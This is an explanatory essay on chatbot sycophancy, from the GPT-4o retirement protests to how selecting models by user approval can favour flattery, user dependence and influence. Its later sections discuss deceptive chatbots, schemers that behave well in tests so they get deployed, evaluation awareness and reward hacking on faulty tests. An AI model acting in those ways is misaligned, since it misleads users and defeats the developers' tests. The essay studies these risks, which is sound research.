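When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They called its successors "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

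In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on February 13, and the protests resumed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat during a live podcast with Altman. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, and some users tried to use that access to train their own copies. Others argued that people with disabilities or chronic illness relied on the model. One called it "a vital accessibility aid", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. OpenAI retired the model as scheduled, but business and education customers kept it inside their own custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

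The campaign was about more than companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% and of practical dependence, such as a work routine built around the model, in 13%. Since 6% showed both, about two-thirds showed neither. Many writers objected on principle to a company taking away a tool they had paid for. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by main theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Both studies count posts rather than people, so a few very active users could account for many of them.

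OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT has 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered 800 million in late 2025, the figure would be 800,000. The percentage also understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users, who still had to select GPT-4o over a newer default.

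Even 2% is a small minority, so OpenAI could apparently drop its most notoriously flattering model without losing many customers. But OpenAI had changed the replacements first, so this was not a clean test. The company says feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got more personality and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Such controls let people who dislike gushing reduce it, which a single warm default does not, but the users who most want validation will presumably increase the warmth. Warmth and accuracy are also hard to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer can make them affirm more of a user's false beliefs, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for caution.

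### How much popularity would less flattery cost?

The answer depends on how closely flattery and popularity go together among the versions a developer could release. In the earlier example with ten candidates and a correlation of 0.2, each round raised the unwanted trait by 0.31 standard deviations. To prevent this, the developer can measure flattery too and choose the candidate with the highest value of

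user score − *k* × flattery

with both in standard deviations. If the correlation is *r*, setting *k* to *r* stops the drift, and the developer keeps √(1 − *r*²) of the gain in user score. Setting *k* to 2*r* makes flattery fall as fast as it would otherwise have risen, and the developer keeps 1 − 2*r*² of the gain.

| Correlation between flattery and user score | Gain kept if flattery stays level | Gain kept if flattery falls |
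|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 28% |

If the correlation is weak, a developer who avoids flattery gives up almost none of the improvement that users would notice, so competition is a poor excuse for not doing it. If the correlation is 0.6, a developer who tries to reduce flattery gives up most of that improvement, and a less careful rival could pull ahead. OpenAI could estimate the real correlation from the candidates it has already tested, but it hasn't published an estimate.

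The calculation also assumes the developer can measure flattery accurately. If a test detects only blunt praise, subtler flattery will keep rising with the user score.

### How sycophantic are the leading models in 2026?

Anthropic tests its models with an automated audit that scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition from 1 (least) to 10. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives the results from the company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Over roughly 4,000 investigations per model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. Both averages are close to the minimum, but a model can have a low average and still behave very badly in a few conversations. It could average about 1.6 by scoring 1 or 2 every time, or by scoring 1 in 93% of conversations and 10 in the other 7%. The share of high scores would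 therefore be more useful than the mean.

The evidence on OpenAI's newer models mostly concerns vulnerable users. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its safety rules in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but if each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 100 replies would still have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation.

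Models also give in more to people who don't want to hear objections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent messages that called for some pushback to 14 models from several companies. The models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases on average when the user signaled that the matter was settled, compared with 14% when the user invited disagreement. Chatbot Arena's voters similarly reward validation most when they have signaled that they want it, so a developer who trains on their votes has little reason to close this gap.

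Isley and colleagues tested whether a model's moral judgment shifts toward the user. They presented conflicts from Reddit twice, once in the user's first-person account and once in a neutral third-person account. The score is the share of conflicts in which the model blames the user more in the neutral version, plus half the share in which the blame is equal, so 0.5 means no net shift. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Meta's older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so the first-person account helped the user 12 percentage points more often than it hurt.

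These are good results for the three newer models, but the test is narrow. A model that often changed its verdict would also score 0.5 if it did so equally in both directions. A neutral retelling of the user's post still relies on the user's account of what happened, so the test can't detect a model that accepts a one-sided story too readily.

### Do some tests penalize good listening?

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* mainly criticizes tests of social sycophancy. Psychologists use "receptiveness" for the habit of showing that you have understood and considered another view, even when you reject it. If a friend shows you a bad poem, you can say that you see why they like it but think it has serious flaws. That reply is receptive without giving in, but a test might count its acknowledgment and positive language as sycophancy.

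Isley and colleagues scored replies on four signs of social sycophancy: a positive tone and three signs from *ELEPHANT* (emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing). Among replies that told the user they were in the wrong, sycophancy scores correlated with receptiveness at 0.64. They then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 98% of cases, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply.

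In an experiment, 200 participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was just as strong among participants who agreed that this person was in the wrong.

The original comments came from a Reddit forum where people can be harsh, so they left plenty of room for improvement. When models rewrote their own replies, quality rose by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already considerate. The participants were also bystanders, and nobody tested whether the person at fault would notice the criticism or listen to it. Very gentle criticism might pass for approval, as might the neutral replies that Cheng and colleagues avoided.

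The objection is strongest against comparisons of tone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes *ELEPHANT* as finding that 11 models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more often than people did. Some of that gap may be ordinary politeness. But good listening doesn't explain why the models so often told each side of the same conflict that it wasn't at fault, because that concerns the verdict, not its tone.

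Developers can make a chatbot more receptive to users without making it much more deferential. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its judgments shifted toward the user, raising its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. They then had the model write its normal answer first and rewrite it with a separate tool that had to preserve the judgment. Its replies became much more receptive, by 1.4 standard deviations of the human comments, while its deference score rose only to 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave similar results. A company could use this method to offer a warmer chatbot, but it would have to generate each answer twice.

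### Asking someone other than the user

Developers could reduce flattery in training by changing whose preferences they use, since the annotators for Community Alignment favored validating replies far less than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators, then rebalancing the data so that examples in which the user is wrong don't mostly reward agreement. They did not train a model on the rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

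According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also worked with 170 mental health professionals in 2025 and has since consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new test. The test checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognizes urgency and encourages people to seek human help. It also covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress, where ordinary flattery is more likely.

Better raters can't solve the whole problem if the developer still chooses which candidate to release based on an A/B test. The developer also has to consider the results of the experts' test when making that choice.

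### Asking the other people in the conflict

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) change the training objective in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. They argue that models flatter partly because training considers only the user, although advice about a quarrel also affects the other people in it. Their method has the model predict how those people would react.

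A frozen copy of the model reads the user's message, lists the people with a stake in the matter and keeps the three most relevant. If a researcher asks whether to let AI write their reviews of conference papers, for example, these might be the papers' authors, the official in charge of the reviews and the researcher's partner. The model being trained then writes ten replies, some from the other people's points of view, because its normal replies might all side with the user. The frozen copy decides whether each reply endorses or criticizes the user's behavior. It also decides whether the user and each of the three other people could accept that verdict, and one objection is enough to veto the reply.

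Training uses pairs made up of a reply *w* that everybody accepted and a reply *l* that somebody vetoed. It adjusts the model to minimize

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]) − (α/|w|) log π(w)

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before training, and |w| is the length of the accepted reply. The first term shrinks when the accepted reply gains probability relative to the vetoed one. That could happen even if both became less likely, so the second term directly rewards making the accepted reply more likely. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and α, set to 0.5, weights the second term.

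The researchers tried this on models from four families, mostly with about 8 billion parameters, and trained a separate version for each kind of prompt.

| Prompts | What was measured | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Gap between model and human endorsement rates | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Endorsement of the user's action | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
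| Conflicts in which Reddit blamed the user | User told they were not in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| The same conflict told by each side | Both sides told they were not in the wrong | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The second row overstates the improvement because the endorsement rate leaves out replies that take no explicit stance. For Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, only 15.7% of replies to harmful plans took a stance before training, compared with 85.5% afterwards. If the rates in the table hold for that model, explicit endorsements were already rare and fell only from about 5 to 3 in every 100 replies, while explicit criticism rose from about 10 to 83. The training mainly taught the model to take a stance, which is useful because silence about a harmful plan can pass for approval.

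Training a model to speak up has a drawback, because the trained model wrongly blamed more users whom Reddit had cleared. Its verdicts were still better overall than those of the other methods. Given both sides of a conflict, it blamed both about as often as it cleared both. Reddit's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, even when the top comment and a model agreed that the user was in the wrong, participants disagreed 27% of the time. A model that reached the 0% target in the third row would therefore be stricter than many people.

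Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the alternative of training the model to stay neutral. That version's reply to a user who had cheated on his girlfriend validated his feelings and didn't address the cheating. Adding "Be critical" to the prompt more than tripled the share of replies that took a stance on harmful plans, to 51%.

The stakeholder method takes a lot of compute because it needs many generations per prompt, but training data made with the 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a model four times as large. The researchers didn't ask users whether they liked the new replies or would come back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated a critical chatbot lower than an endorsing one, so a model trained this way might lose an A/B test. Delivering its verdict more receptively could narrow the gap in ratings.

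### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it's human, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement, and the final law doesn't restrict flattery.

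China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address dependence more directly. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing for addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact. It also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and barred emotional companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. Several of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested obstructed users in this way. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet that standard.

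Lawsuits give developers a more immediate financial reason to avoid flattery. Digital Trends reported that by October 2026, OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. A court can consider what a product did to a particular person, whereas a ban on design goals depends on what the company intended. A developer could make its users dependent without intending to, by repeatedly releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

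## Does this selection favor influence over users?

A chat model's score depends on how users react to it. Better service raises the score, but so can changes in the users, such as coming to rely on the model or to expect praise. A developer who selects by the score alone rewards both, so in principle this selection favors influence over users. In practice, the size of the effect depends on which reactions the developer counts, over what period, and which tests a version must pass before release. Small experimental models have learned to influence simulated users, but there is no good evidence that any commercial chatbot pursues influence over its users as a goal.

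### Side effect, disposition or aim

Influence over users can be a side effect that does nothing to raise the model's score. A chatbot that explains the news would change what its readers believe even if its developer never measured their reactions.

Influence over users can also be a learned disposition, meaning that training or selection favored a behavior because it changed users in a way that raised the score. The small model that learned to talk simulated users out of a trip when it couldn't book their ticket had such a disposition, at least within a conversation.

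Finally, influence can be an aim. The model then chooses its words because it predicts that they will increase its hold on the user.

A habit and an aim can look the same until the usual method stops working. Suppose compliments bring people back to a chatbot, and the developer filters out every compliment. A model with only a habit of complimenting people would not replace the compliments with another way of keeping users until further training taught it one. A model that aims to keep its users would try something else right away, such as ending each chat on a cliffhanger. An aim is therefore harder to remove, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be just as badly off if the cause was a habit or a side effect.

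### Serving users or changing them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the problem for a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what its readers like, by changing their interests so that their clicks become easier to predict, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

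A chat model can gain in the same ways. Suppose half of a chatbot's users approve of 70% of its replies and the other half approve of 50%, for an average of 60%. If four-fifths of the less satisfied half leave, the average rises to about 67%, although no reply has improved and nobody has changed their mind. A developer who looks only at ratings would see progress and miss the loss of users, which retention data would show.

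Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would raise the score, revealed if the training process could pick up on the incentive given enough data and a capable enough model, and pursued if the model behaves that way. An incentive to change users is probably present whenever people rate a chatbot, since their habits and expectations affect their ratings. The developer's method determines whether it is also revealed.

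One experiment used a simple game to show how much the training method matters. In each round, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should still defect, and with the basic training method it almost always did.

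Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of selection, called population-based training. The software trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the software still scored them on a single round. An agent that had cooperated in the previous round began the scored round with an extra point, so it was more likely to survive.

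A developer who chooses among trained versions of a chat model adds a second round of selection to the one in training. Training on thumbs-up ratings might reward each version only for pleasing users in the current reply. But if the developer then compares versions that users have had for some time, a version that has already made its users more favorable toward it has an advantage. This can happen even if nobody intends it and each rating covers only one reply.

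In a simulated news service, the outer round of selection made readers' interests change faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it also produced larger changes in the readership, but only when the recommender was right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate recommenders changed their readers less with the outer round than without it. The simulation was designed so that articles changed readers' interests, and it used a very small neural network, not a language model. The experiment is good evidence that adding a round of selection can strengthen influence, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in any real product.

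### Whose approval should count?

Judging whether a chatbot influenced someone requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) therefore compares an AI system with one that does nothing. Under its definition, the system influences a person if their beliefs, preferences, emotions or anything else that affects their judgments develop differently than they would have with the inactive system. A score creates an incentive for influence if every way of maximizing it influences the person.

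Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. In simplified notation, a system that adds up his reactions over H steps maximizes

r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + … + r(θ_H, a_H)

where aₜ is what the system shows him at step t and θₜ is his state at that step. The first conspiracy theory costs the system 100 points but turns Bob into a believer, who then awards 100 points for each further one. Over two steps the system breaks even, and over three or more it gains. The converted Bob's approval outweighs the original Bob's objection.

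We can't tell from the numbers whether this change was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a child might hate the first piano lesson and love all the later ones. We would judge the two cases differently because we care about how the change came about and what it led to, which the score doesn't measure.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewarded some influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing. A system may try to keep people as they are if only their initial preferences count, while a rule that counts only their final preferences lets it change them in any way they approve of afterwards. They consider ordinary training on human ratings similar to this last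 rule, because people rate a reply after reading it. The reply can therefore win approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

A company might argue that its chatbot does no harm if users are at least as well off as they would be without it. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. In its model, a user doesn't know whether they need emotional support, and a chatbot that can tell earns a fixed payoff whenever the user engages. The user thinks there is a probability *p* that they need support and engages only if that probability reaches a threshold *x*. When *p* is below *x*, the chatbot's best strategy is always to tell people who need support that they do, and also to tell a fraction

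τ = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − x)/x]

of the people who are fine that they need it too.

If *p* is 20% and *x* is 50%, τ is 25%. The misleading chatbot then gets 40% of users to engage, compared with 20% for an honest one, and half of the users it engages don't need support. According to the paper, this deception leaves the user's expected payoff no lower than it would have been without any engagement. But an honest chatbot would raise that payoff. With the paper's numbers, it is 0.4 with either no chatbot or the misleading one, and 0.5 with an honest one.

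The calculation also assumes that users know how often the chatbot misleads them and allow for it. A person who trusts it too much could end up worse off than with no chatbot.

### Why a longer test may not help

Longer tests might not be enough to prevent selection for influence over users. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly on short-term feedback, which suggests that developers should run longer tests, but these can favor a model that fosters reliance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest model wins approval for 60% of its replies every week. A second model encourages users to rely on it, and as they do, its approval rises by three percentage points a week, from 58% in the first week to 79% in the eighth. The honest model wins a one-week test by 60% to 58%, but the second model wins an eight-week test by an average of 68.5% to 60%.

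Longer tests do help avoid selecting models whose appeal fades. Suppose a third model flatters users, starts at 62% and loses one percentage point a week as they tire of the flattery.

| Length of test | Honest model | Model that fosters reliance | Model whose flattery wears thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| 2 weeks | 60% | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| 4 weeks | 60% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| 8 weeks | 60% | 68.5% | 58.5% |

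The honest model doesn't win a test of any length. The flattering model leads for the first two weeks, ties with the model that fosters reliance in the third, and falls behind it from the fourth week on. A gain of 0.6 points a week, slower than in the table, would be enough for the model that fosters reliance to beat the honest one over eight weeks.

Carroll and colleagues describe the same two patterns. Clickbait raises engagement now and erodes trust later, so a system that plans further ahead avoids it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Changing Bob's beliefs increases the system's total reward only if it plans far enough ahead. They also prove a result for a simple case in which a person has two possible states and can't return to the original one. A system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person's state if the average reward afterwards is higher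 than the best average available without the change, however much reward it loses at first.

Approval can rise without manipulation, since a chatbot that learns how someone works, or teaches them to ask better questions, should also get better ratings over time. To tell the difference, a developer could give both groups the honest model in the ninth week. If approval of it is still 60% among its original users but only 50% among those who had the other model, the other model has changed what its users approve of. That result wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse, because people who have used a better assistant may also be harder to please.

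There is little real data on how approval of a chatbot changes over months. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot that had no memory of them. This fits the idea that the users changed rather than the replies.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. If such messages cause people to keep talking, a developer who selects for conversation length will get more of them. But people who are already absorbed in a chatbot may both write more and elicit more of these messages, and the logs can't separate the two explanations. The participants were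 also not typical users, since some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

### From influence to power-seeking

Researchers who worry that advanced AI will seek power usually rely on an argument called instrumental convergence. Money, computing resources and the ability to avoid being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them whatever its ultimate goal is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected.

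An argument from selection doesn't have to assume that most goals favor power. As an invented example, suppose only 2% of candidate models tend to make users rely on them, but each round of selection multiplies the ratio of models with this tendency to those without it by 1.5. If new versions inherit the tendency, 54% of models will have it after ten rounds. A trait that is rare among possible models can therefore become common among the models people use. The argument does require at least a few candidates to have the trait, because selection can't spread a trait that no candidate has.

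*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection described by the biologist Richard Lewontin: AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Chat models meet these conditions because developers compare several candidates, reuse data and methods, and release the ones that score best.

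Hendrycks lists traits that could help an AI spread, including being useful and merely appearing useful, which he links to sycophancy. An AI might also make its operators depend on it, so that they can't easily switch it off, or pressure users into continuing to use it. He calls such behavior selfish without implying that the AI intends it. He compares it to the behavior of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it. The fluke does this without a plan, because its ancestors spread by having the same effect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

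The campaign to save GPT-4o is the closest real example of selection favoring influence over users, because users' attachment helped keep the model in service. The campaign doesn't show that GPT-4o was disposed to create that attachment, let alone that it aimed to. OpenAI eventually retired the model.

Users' attachment to a chatbot is still far from the loss of human control that Hendrycks fears. A chatbot that people dislike losing has some influence over them, but it can't copy itself, acquire money or prevent its developer from shutting it down. Selection by users would lead toward such abilities only if a habit of pleasing people turned into a more general pursuit of influence, or if the model gained the means to act on its own.

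### Is AI development more like breeding?

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would build a model. The criticism is fair, because even the simple calculation above depends heavily on numbers that Hendrycks doesn't estimate. If developers' tests reject a third of the models that foster reliance in each round, the gain from selection disappears and their share stays at 2%. If the tests reject a tenth, their share still grows to about 29% after ten rounds.

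In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make the most detailed criticism. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that these conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders chose those traits and didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

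They also argue that AI development differs from biological evolution because companies copy ideas from one another and engineers make large, planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones. This makes it harder for a trait to build up slowly in one line of models. But when developers copy a popular rival's style, the same trait can spread across the industry.

This criticism weakens the prediction that AI will become ruthless, but it is less effective against the narrower claim about influence over users, because breeders also get side effects they never chose. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Darwin called gradual, unplanned breeding "unconscious selection", and Boudry and Friederich discuss it as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A developer who deliberately picks the version with the best ratings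 and return visits may not know which traits come with it.

Chat models also differ from dogs in that they talk to the people whose reactions decide which version survives. Boudry and Friederich see no need to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders through cuteness, because the breeders' wishes explain the result. With a chatbot, users' wishes may be partly a result of earlier selection. Users who grew used to GPT-4o's warmth asked for more of it in later models, and OpenAI says it took their feedback into account. They may have liked warmth all along, but if GPT-4o increased their desire for it, the model would have influenced its successors through their feedback.

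### "Selected behavior need not reflect a goal"

This objection is correct, and it rules out any direct inference from flattery to a plan for control. *The behavioral selection model*, an essay by the researcher Alex Mallen, explains why behavior in training tells us so little about motives. Its full title is *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Mallen analyzes patterns of computation inside a model that affect its actions. Training strengthens a pattern when the resulting behavior earns reward. (He says that such a pattern gains "influence", but he means its effect on the model's own actions, not on users.)

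Several kinds of model could behave identically in training. One might seek reward, or seek to stay in use, for its own sake. Another, which Mallen calls a schemer, might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well so that the developer will deploy it. A third might be a "kludge", a collection of narrow habits that together score well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives saying sycophantic things to users as an example of such a habit.

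In a kludge, flattery is a disposition that probably appears mainly in situations like those where it was rewarded. For a reward-seeker or a schemer, influence over users could be a means to something else, so the model might try new ways to gain it. We can't tell these cases apart from votes and thumbs-up ratings, because all three models would give the same flattering reply.

Mallen's essay gives arguments for both general motives and narrow habits. Narrow habits work poorly in unfamiliar situations, so varied training may favor more general motives. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough. He also expects that dangerously capable models won't be perfectly adapted to their training, and notes that many current models never discover the cheating that training would reward. For today's chatbots, habits seem the simpler explanation of flattery, since a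 model can learn that praise is well received without a theory of its users.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* instead explains an assistant's behavior by the human-like characters that a model learns to portray when it first trains on text. Rewarding flattering replies might then bring out a people-pleasing character, including traits the developer never rewarded. This could be better or worse than a narrow habit of flattery, depending on the character. A people-pleaser might give in to users more often without wanting any control over them.

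One reader of Mallen's essay also argued that counting the possible goals that would lead to scheming isn't enough, because the way neural networks learn makes some goals much more likely than others. Another thought the most promising methods describe the desired character to the model in ordinary language, which fits poorly into a framework of rewarded behavior. Mallen says his model leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. So the selection argument gives a reason to check whether models aim for influence, but it doesn't show that they are likely to.

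### "Single votes cannot reward lasting influence"

On Chatbot Arena, a model generally gains little by changing a voter's tastes, because the voter's next comparison will probably involve two other models. If one model made a voter more fond of flattery, most of the benefit would go to its rivals. Krueger and colleagues deliberately used a similar arrangement to discourage this kind of influence. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it had made. This brought the unwanted behavior down to nearly the normal level in their simple tests, but it didn't work well in the simulated news service.

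Inside a company's own app, one person may use the same model for months, so a single rating can reflect all of that earlier use. In the illustration above, suppose the developer collects ratings for just one day in the eighth week. The model that fosters reliance wins by 79% to 60%, even though it would lose the longer, one-week test. How long users have already spent with the model can matter more than how long the test lasts. A developer can avoid this by testing on newly assigned users, but will then miss any slow change, good or bad.

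Influence can also carry over within a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimates how people and chatbots affect each other's messages as false beliefs build up. The chatbot's influence on the person was still detectable nine messages later, compared with four for the person's influence on the chatbot. These figures come from a statistical model of conversations, not an experiment, and nine messages is a short time compared with weeks of use. If someone clicks thumbs-up near the end of a long chat, the developer's software may credit the last reply for an effect that began much earlier.

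Developers don't rely on single votes alone. OpenAI employees say that the version of GPT-4o known as HH did well on daily return visits. A developer who chooses versions by such a measure can favor lasting influence over users even if every reward in training covers only one reply. Single votes can also favor a trait whose lasting effects the voters never noticed, in which case the influence is a side effect.

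### "People's preference for agreement is too weak to matter"

On Chatbot Arena, the more validating reply won only 8.6 percentage points more often than the less validating one. This small advantage is a good reason to doubt that the market forces developers to build flattering models, since a developer who measures flattery can keep it from increasing and lose little in user preference. If a developer never measures it, flattery may still build up over several rounds of selection. An average can also hide a large effect on a few users, such as the susceptible 2% of simulated users whose harmful plans a model learned to encourage.

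The larger problem with this objection is that a chatbot can also gain influence by disagreeing, if users find it reliable and begin to accept its conclusions without checking. A model that gives excellent medical advice may have more influence over its users than one that praises their poems. So the small margin in the vote data limits only how much selection could favor influence gained through agreement. It isn't evidence that selection favors other routes to influence, and nobody has measured how much most of them raise a model's score.

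### "Coders and businesses reward other traits"

A programmer wants code that runs, and a company that buys an assistant for its support desk wants problems solved at low cost. These customers can often check the result, and they lose money if the model praises bad work. Many developers sell the same models to businesses and to the public, so demand from businesses could also limit flattery in the consumer product. This fits Boudry and Friederich's point that the outcome depends on what the selectors want.

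The effect depends on how much weight the developer gives to consumers and to businesses. Suppose fostering reliance raises a model's score with consumers by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers its score with businesses by 0.1. The trait then raises the combined score only if consumers count for more than a third of it. A company that earns most of its money from programmers might select against the trait, while the maker of a companion app would have no such customers to give it a reason to. Developers can also give the two groups different versions, so that business scores no longer affect the version consumers use.

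Business buyers can create other pressures. Mallen's example of a flawed incentive is a coding model that earns reward for passing tests, including faulty ones, so appearing to succeed can earn more reward than doing the job properly. Hendrycks adds that an AI is harder to switch off once a company has built it into its daily operations. Customers may therefore stay even if a rival is better. This kind of dependence has little to do with flattery, and ordinary business software creates it too. It gives the supplier power over the customer even if the model has no disposition to seek power.

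### "Backlash and testing push back"

Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, and the company says its later models flatter much less. In *Sweet Little Lies*, the chatbot also lies less to skeptical users. If the user in the earlier example engages only when the chance of needing support reaches 80% instead of 50%, the chatbot's best strategy is to mislead roughly 6% of the people who are fine, down from 25%. If it lied more often, its message would be too unreliable for the user to act on.

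People do notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep them engaged and attract subscribers. Others blamed the training process or users' own wish for validation. These comments come from people who noticed the flattery, so they can't show how many others missed it. Noticing flattery also may not stop it from influencing people. In the experiment with warning labels, people trusted a flattering chatbot less after a warning but remained almost as sure that they were right.

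Backlash also works only against traits that people can notice and dislike. It can remove a chatbot that calls every idea genius but leave one that agrees more subtly. A user who has slowly come to rely on a model may have no complaint.

Deliberate testing can also find behavior that users never report. Mallen argues that tests outside training force a badly motivated model to choose between earning the most reward and avoiding detection, since the behavior that earns the most reward may be what the tests detect. Such tests work well against crude habits but less well against a schemer, which would behave well in tests in order to be deployed. Repeated testing can also lead developers to train a model, in effect, to pass the test. Mallen says this seems to have happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became better at recognizing evaluations.

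Boudry and Friederich reply that a model must already have selfish aims before it would hide them, so deception can't explain where the aims came from. If selfishness grew slowly over many versions, developers would have many chances to notice it and select against it. That is a good answer for traits developers test for, but before April 2025 OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy.
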